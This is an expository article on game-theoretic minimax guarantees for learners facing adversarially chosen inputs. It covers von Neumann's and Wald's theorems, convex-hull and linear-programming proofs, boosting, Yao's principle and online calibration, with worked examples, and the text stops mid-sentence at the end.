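# Guaranteeing low loss against adversarially chosen inputs: the sup-inf formulation and its finite approximations

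## The game between an adversary who picks inputs and a learner who picks hypotheses

Machine learning researchers usually judge a predictor by its average performance. They assume that inputs come from some probability distribution and try to bound the fraction on which the predictor errs. A stricter standard drops that assumption. An adversary picks the inputs to make the predictor fail, and the learner wants a bound on its loss that holds whatever the adversary does. Statisticians have worked on problems of this form since the late 1930s, and such problems now arise in online learning, robust classification and AI safety. *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI alignment research) that sets out an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives a typical safety motive: developers want systems with parts that analyse how the system might go wrong, and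 training on adversarial examples is one model of that.

A learner who knew how the adversary chooses inputs could often find a predictor with low loss. Much of the theory concerns the conditions under which this implies that a single way of predicting, chosen without knowing the adversary's plan, does just as well against every plan. To state these conditions, one has to treat the situation as a game.

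### Inputs, hypotheses and loss

The adversary chooses an *input* $x$, such as an image or an email, from a set $X$. The learner chooses a *hypothesis* $h$, such as a classifier or one setting of a neural network's weights, from a set $H$. The *loss* $\ell(h,x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly $h$ does on $x$. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, use the simplest version, where the loss is 1 if $h$ mislabels $x$ and 0 otherwise. They call the matrix of these losses, with one row per hypothesis and one column per input, a mistake matrix.

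The loss $\ell(h,x)$ has no label argument because in Freund and Schapire's game each input $x$ has exactly one correct label. If the same input can carry different labels with different probabilities, such as an email that half its readers would call spam, then $\ell(h,x)$ is the average loss over those labels. In both cases the adversary controls only the input. An adversary who could also pick the label after seeing the prediction could make every prediction wrong, so no learner could guarantee low loss.

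Both players may randomise. The *adversary's distribution* $P$ is a probability distribution over inputs, and the *learner's mixture* $Q$ is a probability distribution over hypotheses, from which the learner draws one at random whenever an input comes in. Game theorists call a single choice a pure strategy and a distribution over choices a mixed strategy. The *expected loss* is the average over both draws,

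$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,\ell(h,x),$$

which for finite sets is just the sum of $Q(h)\,P(x)\,\ell(h,x)$ over all pairs. On infinite sets one has to say which distributions count. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, avoids most of the technicalities by admitting only distributions that put all their weight on countably many choices.

### Who moves first

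A finite set of numbers has a largest and a smallest member, but an infinite set may lack one or both. For example, the numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, so they have no largest member. The *supremum* of a set, written sup, is the smallest number that no member exceeds, which here is 1. The *infimum*, written inf, is the largest number that no member falls below, which here is 1/2, the set's smallest member. Readers can treat sup as max and inf as min almost everywhere, except that when no choice reaches the infimum, the learner can only get as close to it as it likes.

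Suppose that the adversary has to commit first. It announces $P$, and the learner answers with the hypothesis that does best against $P$. Knowing this, the adversary looks for the distribution whose best answer is as bad as possible. The resulting expected loss is the *sup-inf value*:

$$\underline V \;=\; \sup_{P}\;\inf_{h\in H}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,\ell(h,x).$$

Now let the learner commit first. It announces its mixture $Q$, the adversary replies with the most damaging input, and the learner looks for the mixture that suffers least from this treatment. That gives the *inf-sup value*:

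$$\overline V \;=\; \inf_{Q}\;\sup_{x\in X}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\ell(h,x).$$

In both formulas, the player who moves first has the outermost symbol. The value that matters to the learner is $\overline V$, because it is the best bound the learner can guarantee without knowing what the adversary will do.

In each formula, the player who moves first picks a distribution and the player who moves second makes a single choice. The second player would not do better by randomizing. Rakhlin points out in *Online Methods in Machine Learning* that the best reply to a known distribution can always be a pure strategy, because an average of several losses is never below the smallest or above the largest. So a mixture of hypotheses with low expected loss on every input also has low expected loss against every distribution over inputs.

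Moving second ought to be an advantage, and at any rate it never hurts. Take any $P$ and any $Q$. Then

$$\inf_{h}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,\ell(h,x)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,\ell(h,x)\;\le\;\sup_{x}\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\ell(h,x),$$

again because an average lies between the extremes (and because, for bounded losses, the order of averaging makes no difference). The left end does not involve $Q$ and the right end does not involve $P$, so one can take the supremum over $P$ on the left and the infimum over $Q$ on the right, and $\underline V\le\overline V$ follows. The difference $\overline V-\underline V$ is the *duality gap*. It measures how much the order of moves matters.

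### Three inputs and three hypotheses

Let there be three inputs and three hypotheses, with each hypothesis wrong on exactly one input and no two wrong on the same one. The losses are:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A learner who commits to a single hypothesis has worst-case loss 1. If it announces $h_2$, the adversary sends $x_2$.

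A learner who commits to the uniform mixture of the three hypotheses has expected loss 1/3 on every input, because exactly one hypothesis gets each input wrong. No other mixture does better. If the learner plays $h_1,h_2,h_3$ with probabilities $q_1,q_2,q_3$, its expected loss on $x_i$ is $q_i$, and the adversary sends the input with the largest $q_i$. The largest $q_i$ is at least 1/3 because the three probabilities add up to 1, so $\overline V=1/3$.

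For the sup-inf value, the adversary first announces probabilities $p_1,p_2,p_3$ for the inputs. Hypothesis $h_i$ then has expected loss $p_i$, so the learner picks the hypothesis with the smallest $p_i$. Against the distribution $(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$, for instance, it plays $h_3$, with expected loss 0.2. The smallest of three probabilities is at most 1/3, and the adversary achieves 1/3 by making them equal. So $\underline V=1/3$ as well, and the duality gap is zero.

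The two orders of play would give different losses if each player had to make a single choice. If the adversary names one input first, the loss is 0, because two of the three hypotheses are right on it. If the learner names one hypothesis first, the loss is 1. The same happens in Rakhlin's example, matching pennies, where each player picks a bit and the learner loses 1 if the bits differ. With single choices the two orders again give 0 and 1, but both give 1/2 once the player who commits first may randomise. If the three-by-three example is extended to $n$ inputs and $n$ hypotheses on the same pattern, both values are $1/n$. With $n=100$, the learner can therefore have expected loss 0.01 on every input by randomising, even though every hypothesis is wrong on some input.

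The figure of 1/3 is the probability, over the learner's own draws, that it gets any given input wrong. This assumes that the adversary doesn't see the draw. In Holzman's description of the game, the player who moves second knows the other's mixture "but not its realization". The learner can therefore publish $Q$ without raising this probability, but it has to keep the draw secret. An adversary who saw that $h_2$ had come up would send $x_2$ every time, which would remove the benefit of mixing. A learner who draws one hypothesis and uses it for a thousand inputs runs much the same risk, since an adversary who can watch the errors will soon work out which hypothesis it faces.

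The sup-inf value relies on the same assumption with the roles reversed. The learner knows $P$ but must pick its hypothesis before the input arrives. If it saw the input first, its loss in the example would be 0.

### Von Neumann and Wald

The reasoning about who moves first goes back to John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (on the theory of parlour games), which he had presented to the mathematics seminar in Göttingen in December 1926. In his two-player game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Von Neumann asked what a player could still secure if the opponent did know the choice. One player can secure the max-min of the payoff, and the other can hold it down to the min-max. If the two values are equal, they are the natural outcome of the game. Because they often differ, he let each player assign probabilities to the available strategies and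 pick one at random, and he proved that the two values are then always equal when each side has finitely many strategies. Émile Borel had studied such games in papers of the early 1920s without proving the theorem, and von Neumann wrote that he heard of those papers only while correcting his page proofs. Kjeldsen (2001), who follows von Neumann's analysis step by step in *John von Neumann’s Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, thinks the dates support his account.

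She also reports the criticism that von Neumann's solution is too defensive because it identifies the best a player can do in the worst possible case. This is hardly an objection for a learner who expects hostile inputs.

Abraham Wald brought the idea into statistics. According to Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, Wald's 1939 paper already contained loss and risk functions, Bayes solutions and minimax solutions, though not always under those names. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site, mentions a difference of opinion over how much the paper owed to von Neumann. Wald said he recognised the connection with games in 1945, and *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) lays it out term by term. Nature picks the true distribution of the data, and the experimenter picks a decision function, a rule for turning observations into decisions. The experimenter's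 loss is the risk, the expected cost of applying that rule when that distribution is the true one. Nature's choice corresponds to the input, and the decision function to the hypothesis. A mixed strategy for Nature is what a Bayesian would call a prior, and the one most damaging to the experimenter is the "least favorable" prior.

Wald admitted that the analogy is incomplete in one respect, because we can hardly claim that Nature wants to maximise the experimenter's risk. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice. The analogy needs no such defence when a real attacker picks the inputs.

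### The argument in three steps

Let $\varepsilon$ be the loss that the learner is prepared to accept. The argument runs as follows.

1. For every adversary's distribution $P$, some hypothesis $h$ has expected loss at most $\varepsilon$. In other words, $\underline V\le\varepsilon$.
2. The order of moves makes no difference: $\overline V=\underline V$.
3. Therefore $\overline V\le\varepsilon$, and one mixture $Q$ has expected loss at most $\varepsilon$ on every input. If no mixture reaches the infimum, the bound is $\varepsilon$ plus a margin as small as one likes.

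In the three-by-three example, step 1 is the fact that the smallest of three probabilities is at most 1/3. Given the exchange, this is enough to prove that some mixture has expected loss 1/3 on every input. The proof does not identify that mixture. We can guess it from the symmetry in this example, but in most cases we can't.

Step 1 is usually the easy one because the learner gets to see $P$ before it answers. Its task is then the ordinary one of doing well on a known distribution, and it may use a different hypothesis for each $P$. For some losses there is even a formula for how well it can do. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, let the adversary pick a joint distribution of inputs and labels from a limited set, and allow the learner any prediction rule at all, randomised ones included. When $P$ is known, the best rule predicts the most probable label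 for each input, and its chance of error is

$$1-\sum_x \max_y P(x,y),$$

with $x$ running over inputs and $y$ over labels. Nobody has to search through hypotheses to compute this. It is also a concave function of $P$, so what remains is to maximise a concave function over a convex set, and Farnia and Tse can do this efficiently for the sets of distributions that they construct. Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors on a training sample, by contrast, is NP-hard. The comparison is not quite like for like, since their learner is free to leave the class of deterministic linear rules, and they themselves regard the move to randomised rules as an important part of what makes the problem tractable.

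*MixMax* (2024) applies a similar idea to models that have to serve several groups of users. The adversary picks a mixture of the groups. The loss is typically not convex in the model's parameters, which causes trouble for existing methods. If the learner picks a bounded function instead of parameters, the sup and inf can be exchanged, and for cross-entropy and mean squared error a simple convex optimisation yields the adversary's best mixture.

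Some researchers assume step 1. Boosting methods combine many hypotheses that are barely better than chance into an accurate one. Freund and Schapire start from a "weak" learning algorithm that, for some fixed $\gamma>0$ and any distribution over inputs, finds a hypothesis with error at most $1/2-\gamma$, so the sup-inf value is also at most $1/2-\gamma$.

Computer scientists also use the exchange in the opposite direction, to prove that a problem is hard. Here the hypotheses are algorithms. Yao's 1977 principle says that every function on a finite domain that outputs one bit has a distribution of inputs on which computing it to a given error is as hard as on worst-case inputs. To show that no randomised algorithm copes with the worst case, one can therefore look for a single hard distribution. Ben-David and Blais restate and refine the principle in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*.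 They warn that the distribution depends on the error level, so one that is hard at a moderate error level may be easy at another.

Step 2 needs a theorem because the inequality that always holds, $\underline V\le\overline V$, does not turn an upper bound on $\underline V$ into one on $\overline V$. Each distribution has its own good hypothesis, but these may all be different, and nothing so far shows that one mixture of them does well against every distribution. When the players make single choices instead of choosing distributions, the exchange fails in the three-by-three example, where the two orders give 0 and 1.

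Allowing mixtures fixes that example, but not every game. In Wald's counterexample, each player names a positive integer and the larger number wins. The learner's loss is 1 if the adversary wins and 0 otherwise. If the adversary announces its distribution first, the learner can name a number so large that the adversary beats it with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so step 1 holds for every $\varepsilon>0$. But if the learner announces a mixture first, the adversary can name a number that almost always wins, so every mixture has worst-case loss 1. The duality gap is therefore 1, the largest possible for this loss. If the integers are capped at some largest number $N$, both players name $N$, and it no longer matters who goes first.

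## Finitely many inputs: how a bound on the sup-inf value becomes a guarantee

Capping both players' integers at $N$ removed the duality gap from Wald's game. Capping only the adversary's integers would have been enough, since the learner could then name $N$ and never lose. More generally, if the adversary has finitely many inputs and the loss is bounded, the order of moves makes no difference, however many hypotheses the learner has.

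### The theorem and its proof

Let $F=\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$ be the set of inputs, let $H$ be any non-empty set of hypotheses, possibly infinite, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. Then

$$\sup_{P}\;\inf_{h\in H}\;\sum_{i=1}^n P(x_i)\,\ell(h,x_i)\;=\;\inf_{Q}\;\max_{i}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\ell(h,x_i).$$

We write $V_F$ for this common value. Von Neumann's theorem covers the case where both sets are finite, and in 1945 Wald published the version that requires only one of them to be finite.

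The proof represents each hypothesis $h$ by its list of losses, $L(h)=(\ell(h,x_1),\dots,\ell(h,x_n))$, which is a point in the cube $[0,1]^n$. A learner who plays $h$ with probability 0.3 and $h'$ with probability 0.7 has expected losses $0.3\,L(h)+0.7\,L(h')$, a point on the segment between $L(h)$ and $L(h')$. The expected losses of all mixtures of finitely many hypotheses therefore form the convex hull $C$ of the points $L(h)$, which is the smallest set that contains these points and the segment between any two of its own members. The learner wants a point of $C$ whose largest coordinate is small. Let $v$ be the infimum of the largest coordinate over $C$.

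1. Let $D$ be the set of points whose coordinates are all below $v$. It is convex, and it has no point in common with $C$, because such a point would have a largest coordinate below $v$.
2. Some hyperplane (a line if $n=2$, a plane if $n=3$) separates any two disjoint convex sets in $n$-dimensional space. So there are weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, not all zero, and a number $b$ such that $\sum_i w_i z_i\le b$ for every $z$ in $D$ and $\sum_i w_i z_i\ge b$ for every $z$ in $C$.
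3. No weight is negative. The coordinates of points in $D$ can be as far below zero as one likes, so a negative $w_i$ would let $\sum_i w_i z_i$ exceed $b$.
4. Divide the weights and $b$ by the sum of the weights. The inequalities still hold, and the weights now add up to 1. They are an adversary's distribution, $P(x_i)=w_i$.
5. $D$ has points as close as one likes to $(v,\dots,v)$, where the weighted sum is $v$, so $b\ge v$. Hence every $L(h)$ has $\sum_i P(x_i)\,\ell(h,x_i)\ge v$.

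Therefore, no hypothesis has expected loss below $v$ against this $P$, which makes the sup-inf value at least $v$. The inf-sup value is at most $v$, because the learner can pick a point of $C$ whose largest coordinate is arbitrarily close to $v$. The sup-inf value never exceeds the inf-sup value, so both equal $v$.

An example with two inputs fits on a sheet of paper:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
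| $h_1$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| $h_2$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A learner who has to pick one hypothesis should pick $h_3$, whose worst-case loss is 0.4. But playing $h_1$ with probability 0.4 and $h_2$ with probability 0.6 gives expected loss 0.36 on both inputs. The separating line through $(0,\,0.9)$ and $(0.6,\,0)$ is $0.6\,z_1+0.4\,z_2=0.36$. Its coefficients give the adversary's best distribution, which plays $x_1$ with probability 0.6 and $x_2$ with probability 0.4. Against this distribution, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both have expected loss 0.36 and $h_3$ has 0.4, so the best mixture does not include $h_3$.

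The proof constructs a best distribution for the adversary, but the learner may have no best mixture. Suppose $H$ consists of hypotheses $h_1,h_2,h_3,\dots$, where $h_k$ has loss $1/k$ on every input. Then $V_F=0$, but no mixture has loss 0. The guarantee therefore sometimes needs an extra margin.

### How many hypotheses the mixture needs

The learner never has to mix more than $n+1$ hypotheses. Suppose that a mixture uses $m>n+1$ of them, $h_1,\dots,h_m$, with positive probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_m$. The differences $L(h_j)-L(h_1)$ for $j\ge 2$ are more than $n$ vectors in $n$-dimensional space, so they are linearly dependent. This gives numbers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, not all zero, with

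$$\sum_j a_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j a_j\,L(h_j)=0.$$

Replacing each $q_j$ by $q_j-t\,a_j$ keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1 and the expected loss on every input unchanged, for any $t$. We increase $t$ from zero until the first probability reaches zero, then drop that hypothesis. Repeating this leaves at most $n+1$ hypotheses. This result is Carathéodory's theorem on convex hulls. So for any $\delta>0$, some mixture of at most $n+1$ hypotheses has expected loss at most $V_F+\delta$ on every input. If $H$ is finite, $\delta$ can be zero.

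We can remove one more hypothesis, leaving at most $n$. The point that represents the mixture lies in the hull of $n+1$ points. If we lower all its coordinates at the same rate until it is about to leave that hull, it ends up on a face with at most $n$ corners, and the loss has gone down on every input. The three-by-three example needs all three hypotheses. If the mixture had only two, one of them would have probability at least 1/2, and the adversary would send the input that hypothesis gets wrong.

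A learner that has to cover a thousand inputs therefore needs at most a thousand hypotheses, even if $H$ is a continuum such as all settings of a network's weights. The proof does not give a practical way to choose them.

### The linear program

If $H$ is finite too, the learner's problem is a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear function under linear constraints:

$$\text{minimise }\lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h}Q(h)\,\ell(h,x_i)\le\lambda\ \text{ for each } i,\quad \sum_h Q(h)=1,\quad Q(h)\ge 0.$$

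The unknowns are $\lambda$ and the probabilities $Q(h)$, and there is one loss constraint for each input. Every linear program has a dual, and the dual of this one is the adversary's problem:

$$\text{maximise }\mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}P(x_i)\,\ell(h,x_i)\ge\mu\ \text{ for each } h,\quad \sum_i P(x_i)=1,\quad P(x_i)\ge 0.$$

The duality theorem of linear programming makes the two optimal values equal, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) derives von Neumann's theorem this way. Duality also implies that the adversary puts probability only on inputs where the learner's best mixture has its maximum loss, and that the learner uses only hypotheses that are best responses to $P$. This is why $h_3$ dropped out of the two-input example.

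The textbook is right to treat the minimax theorem and the duality theorem of linear programming as equivalent, although a full proof took a long time. George Dantzig, who developed linear programming, tried to derive the duality theorem from von Neumann's minimax theorem. As *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) explains, he combined a program, its dual and the condition that their values agree into one system $Mz\ge 0$, and looked for a solution whose last coordinate is positive. An optimal strategy in the game with payoff matrix $-M$ solves the system, but its last coordinate may be zero. For that case Dantzig needed Farkas' lemma, which is equivalent to the duality theorem. Ilan Adler later completed the derivation. According to *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024), Dantzig also credited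 von Neumann with the duality theorem, though the first written proof is by Albert Tucker and his students Harold Kuhn and David Gale. *On the equivalence between the minimax theorem and strong duality* (2023) extends the connection to conic programs, which include some games with infinitely many strategies.

The program has one variable per hypothesis, so it is too large to write down when the hypotheses are the weight settings of a neural network. Methods that work at that scale find a mixture by repeated play, computing only best responses.

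### From a mixture to one fixed predictor

A learner that mixes has to draw a hypothesis at random for each input and keep the draw secret, except in two common situations.

If the loss is convex in the prediction, the learner can average the hypotheses' predictions, because the loss of the average prediction is at most the average of the losses. For example, suppose two equally likely hypotheses predict 0.2 and 0.6 where the right answer is 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05, while the average prediction, 0.4, has squared error 0.01. In Rakhlin's version, a lemma about games, the learner gains nothing by randomising if the loss is convex in the learner's move and the set of moves is convex. The second condition ensures that the learner may use the average predictor. Averaging the weights of two networks has no such guarantee, because the loss is usually not convex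 in the weights.

Classification errors are not convex in this sense, and the average of "spam" and "not spam" is not a label, so the learner can take a vote instead. Suppose that each input has one correct label out of two and that, on each input, the mixture $Q$ errs with probability below 1/2. Then hypotheses that are right on that input hold more than half of the probability in $Q$. A fixed predictor that takes a majority vote, with each hypothesis weighted by its probability, is therefore right on every input. In the three-by-three example, two of the three hypotheses are right on any given input, so voting reduces the loss from the randomised learner's expected 1/3 to zero.

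The vote also removes the need for secrecy, because an adversary who inspects the whole predictor still finds no input in $F$ that it gets wrong. But the vote usually lies outside $H$, as it does in the example, where none of the three hypotheses is right everywhere. A learner who must deploy a member of $H$ therefore can't use it. If labels are noisy, the vote can err, but its expected loss is at most twice that of the mixture, because whenever the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the mixture's weight are wrong too.

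### Boosting as an exchange

Boosting assumes only that, for every distribution over the $n$ inputs, some hypothesis has error at most $1/2-\gamma$. The theorem then gives a single mixture of hypotheses that errs on each input with probability at most $1/2-\gamma$. Because this is below $1/2$, the mixture's weighted majority vote is correct on all $n$ inputs.

Zhang and Sullivant (2021), in *More on weak learnability; Margin-based generalization bounds*, write out the argument with labels $+1$ and $-1$. The product $h(x)\,y(x)$ of prediction and correct label is 1 when $h$ is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so an error of at most $1/2-\gamma$ under $P$ is the same as

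$$\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,h(x)\,y(x)\;\ge\;2\gamma .$$

The exchange turns this into a mixture $Q$ with $\sum_h Q(h)\,h(x)\,y(x)\ge 2\gamma$ for every $x$. The left side is the margin of the vote on $x$, which is the total weight of the hypotheses that are correct on $x$ minus the total weight of those that are wrong. With $\gamma=0.05$, every hypothesis the learner finds may be wrong 45% of the time, and the weighted vote is still correct on every input, by at least 55 to 45.

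Zhang and Sullivant state the result for a general domain, but their proof covers only finite sets of inputs because it applies von Neumann's theorem for finite matrices. The proof still works when $H$ is infinite, since hypotheses with two possible labels can label $n$ inputs in at most $2^n$ ways.

The converse needs only the easy inequality. If some weighted vote has margin at least $2\gamma$ on every input, then its average margin under any $P$ is also at least $2\gamma$, and so is that of at least one of the voters. The weak assumption is therefore equivalent to the existence of the vote. This makes the result less surprising than it sounds, because assuming that $H$ has a slightly useful hypothesis for every distribution amounts to assuming that a weighted vote over $H$ can already express the correct labelling. The assumption must hold even for distributions concentrated on the few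 hardest inputs, where it may well fail.

The margin also helps with inputs outside the list, if these come from the same source. For a finite $H$, Zhang and Sullivant bound the error of a vote on the distribution that produced $m$ training inputs. With probability $1-\delta$ it is at most the fraction of training inputs with margin $\theta$ or less, plus a term of order

$$\frac1\theta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{m}}.$$

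If all margins are at least $2\gamma$, setting $\theta=\gamma$ makes the first part of the bound zero. But the bound concerns average performance on inputs from a fixed distribution, and low loss is harder to guarantee against an adversary who can choose inputs outside the list.

### Boosting with other losses

The boundary at error 1/2 depends on counting all mistakes equally. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2024), in *Of Dice and Games*, ask what replaces it when a false positive costs $w_+$ and a false negative costs $w_-$. They consider learners that guarantee expected cost at most $z$ (up to sampling error) under every distribution. For two labels they find no middle ground. Either $z$ is so high that a biased coin achieves it without looking at the input, or one can combine the learner's predictors into one with cost as close to zero as desired. The dividing line is

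$$V(w)=\frac{w_+\,w_-}{w_++w_-}.$$

This is the value of a small zero-sum game in which the predictor picks a label, the environment picks the true label, and the predictor incurs the resulting loss. Suppose that missing an illness has loss 1 and a false alarm has loss 1/4. A predictor that predicts "ill" with probability $p$ has expected loss $p/4$ on a healthy patient and $1-p$ on an ill one. Both equal 0.2 at $p=0.8$, which matches the formula. If both errors have loss 1, the formula gives 1/2.

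The voting argument shows why any guaranteed cost below this value is enough on a finite list of patients. Suppose the learner guarantees 0.19 under every distribution. By the exchange, some mixture has expected cost at most 0.19 on every patient. If the patient is ill, at most 19% of the weight votes "healthy", so at least 81% votes "ill". If the patient is healthy, at most $0.19/0.25=76\%$ votes "ill". A rule that declares a patient ill when at least 80% of the weight votes "ill" is therefore always right, though an ordinary majority might raise false alarms. In general, such a cut-off exists when $z/w_+<1-z/w_-$, which is equivalent to $z<V(w)$.

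The proof by Bressan and colleagues uses von Neumann's theorem three times: to combine the weak predictors, as in ordinary boosting, to analyse the boosting algorithm, and to define the coin. They also treat learners that must keep several costs down at once, such as separate limits on false positives and false negatives. If, for every weighted average of the costs, some learner meets the same weighted average of the limits, then one can combine these learners into one that meets all the limits together. This is again a minimax exchange, in which the adversary picks the weights.

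With more than two labels, a guarantee can sometimes be boosted only partway. For ordinary classification error and $k$ labels, the thresholds are $1/2, 2/3, \dots, (k-1)/k$, and a guarantee between two of them can be boosted down to the lower one. For example, with three labels and a guarantee of 0.6, the mixture puts at least 0.4 of its weight on the correct label of each input. One wrong label may get the remaining 0.6 and win the vote, but the two wrong labels can't both beat the correct one. The correct label is therefore always among the top two, and choosing between them by coin toss gives error 1/2. For several costs at once and more than two labels, a full classification of which guarantees can be boosted, and how far, is still an open problem.

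### Lower bounds from the easy inequality

Proving that a task is hard with Yao's principle requires only the inequality $\underline V\le\overline V$, which holds in every game. A randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if every deterministic algorithm does badly against a single input distribution $P$, every randomised algorithm does badly on some input.

For example, suppose a prize lies in one of $n$ boxes and the algorithm opens $k$ of them. The input is the prize's position, and the loss is 1 if the algorithm misses the prize. If all positions are equally likely, every deterministic algorithm misses it with probability $1-k/n$. So every randomised algorithm misses it with at least that probability for some position. With three boxes and two openings, the losses are those of the three-by-three example, and the bound is 1/3.

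None of this requires von Neumann's theorem. For a finite set of inputs, the theorem adds that some distribution gives exactly the right bound. Ben-David and Blais warn that this distribution depends on the error level. They work with the *bias* of an algorithm, which is 1 minus twice its error, so that guessing has bias 0. If a distribution produces a trivial input with probability $\gamma$ and a very hard one otherwise, reaching a small error on it takes a lot of resources, but an algorithm that solves the trivial inputs and guesses on the rest has bias $\gamma$ and uses almost none.

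Let $R$ be the amount of resources needed to compute a function with error at most 1/3 on every input. Repeating an algorithm of bias $\gamma$ about $1/\gamma^2$ times and taking the majority answer reduces its error to at most 1/3, so achieving bias $\gamma$ on every input requires resources at least on the order of $\gamma^2R$. The usual principle gives a separate hard distribution for each $\gamma$. Ben-David and Blais prove that in several models of computation, including those that count the input bits an algorithm reads, this lower bound holds for every $\gamma$ under a single distribution.

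Their proof exchanges the order of play in a game over the ratio of cost to a score, rather than over the error at a fixed cost. The algorithms output a degree of confidence instead of a bare answer, and under their scoring rule an algorithm with score $\gamma$ needs only about $1/\gamma$ repetitions to become reliable. Scoring by the squared bias would give the same rate, but the squared bias lacks the convexity properties that the minimax theorem for ratios requires.

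### One exchange per round

The theorem is also useful in algorithms that make predictions in rounds. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, consider forecasts such as how severe a patient's illness will be in two days. In each round, the learner sees the patient's features, announces a number between 0 and 1, and then learns the true label. An adversary chooses the features and labels. It can use everything from earlier rounds, but must fix the label's distribution before the learner draws its forecast.

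No learner can be accurate against such an adversary, so Gupta and colleagues aim for calibration. In the rounds in which the forecast was about 0.3, the labels should average about 0.3, and this should hold within each of many overlapping groups of patients. They divide the forecasts into $n$ buckets and keep track of the accumulated error for every group and bucket. A single quantity $L$, a sum of exponentials of these errors, is small only if all of them are small. If the learner forecasts $\mu$ in bucket $i$, the expected increase of $L$ in the next round is at most

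$$\eta\,\bigl(\mathbb E[y]-\mu\bigr)\,C_i+2\eta^2L,$$

where $y$ is the label, $\eta$ is a small constant, and $C_i$ is a number computed from the past errors in that bucket. Roughly, $C_i$ is positive if forecasts in the bucket have been too low for patients like this one.

A learner who knew the label's distribution would forecast its mean, and the first term would vanish. This bounds the sup-inf value of a one-round game in which the label is the input and the forecast is the hypothesis. Exchanging the sup and inf then gives a randomised forecast that meets the same bound in expectation against every label.

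To apply the theorem, Gupta and colleagues restrict the learner to the grid $\{0,\,1/(rn),\,2/(rn),\dots,1\}$, where $r$ can be as large as one likes. Without this restriction, they would need a version of the theorem for infinite sets, which usually requires continuity, and $C_i$ jumps at the edges of buckets. In this game the exchange would still hold without a grid. The bound is linear in $y$, so the adversary may as well choose between the labels 0 and 1, and with only two inputs the learner's set can be infinite. But the grid also ensures that the learner has a best mixture. Without it, the learner might need to forecast the largest number below 0.3, which doesn't exist.

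With two inputs, a mixture of two hypotheses should be enough, and the explicit algorithm never uses more. It forecasts 1 if $C_i$ is positive in every bucket and 0 if $C_i$ is negative in every bucket. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring buckets where $C_i$ has opposite signs or is zero in at least one. It then randomises between the edge they share and the grid point just below, with probabilities that make the average of $C_i$ zero, so the bound doesn't depend on the label. With $n=10$ and $r=1000$, the two forecasts might be 0.2999 and 0.3. A doctor would not notice the difference, but the algorithm needs some randomness because no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated in this sense against an adversary.

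After $T$ rounds, with $|\mathcal G|$ groups, the expected calibration error is at most

$$\frac{1}{rn}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal G|\,n)}{T}},$$

where the error in each group and bucket counts in proportion to the share of rounds that fall there. For 100 groups, 10 buckets and 100,000 rounds the second term is about 0.025. The grid with $r=1000$ adds 0.0001, and a finer one would not slow the algorithm down.

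The same plan gets harder for other kinds of forecast. When the learner also has to predict the variance or a higher moment of the labels, the bound is no longer linear in the label. Gupta and colleagues restore linearity by letting the adversary pick each of the first $k$ moments separately, even in combinations that no real distribution has. This can only help the adversary, so a guarantee in the larger game also holds in the original one. For prediction intervals that should contain the label 95% of the time, even the usually easy step can fail, because if the label is known for certain, every interval contains it with probability 0 or 1.

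*Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning* (Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan, 2026) uses the exchange for several objectives at once. It assumes that for any distribution of the label, one prediction is optimal for all objectives and has expected loss at most zero on each. In every round the learner faces a weighted sum of the objectives, and the exchange (here by Sion's theorem, an extension of von Neumann's) yields a possibly random prediction whose weighted loss is at most zero for every label. Because this holds in each round separately, it holds over any stretch of rounds. The learner also uses a rule that shifts weight towards objectives on which it has recently done badly. When the rule is tuned to windows of $\tau$ rounds, this guarantee and the rule together bound the worst average loss over any such window by a term of order $\sqrt{\log(|\mathcal L|\,\tau)/\tau}$, where $|\mathcal L|$ is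 the number of objectives.

Whether the learner has to randomise depends on the objectives, as with averaging above. Kaur and colleagues mostly want forecasts that have no systematic error in any group and are at least as accurate as an existing forecast. Both objectives are convex in the prediction, so the learner can predict a single number each round without randomising. Calibration within buckets is not convex, and the calibrated method they use for comparison has a grid with $r=1000$. They tested the methods on hourly electricity demand at a US utility, with groups defined by temperature. Over two-week windows, the group errors of their method stayed close to zero, while those of the version tuned to the whole period varied widely. The calibrated method was slower to remove such errors, even though calibration is the stronger requirement in theory.

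## From finite sets of inputs to all inputs: when the argument holds and when it fails

The finite theorem does not apply directly if the adversary can choose any point of a continuous space, or texts of any length. It still applies to each finite set $F$ of inputs. If $V_F\le v$ for every finite $F$, then for each $F$ the learner has a mixture with expected loss at most $v$, plus a small margin, on every input in $F$. But the mixture may depend on $F$, and the learner needs a single mixture that works for all inputs.

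Bounds on $V_F$ follow from a bound on the sup-inf value, because restricting the adversary to $F$ can only weaken it. In general,

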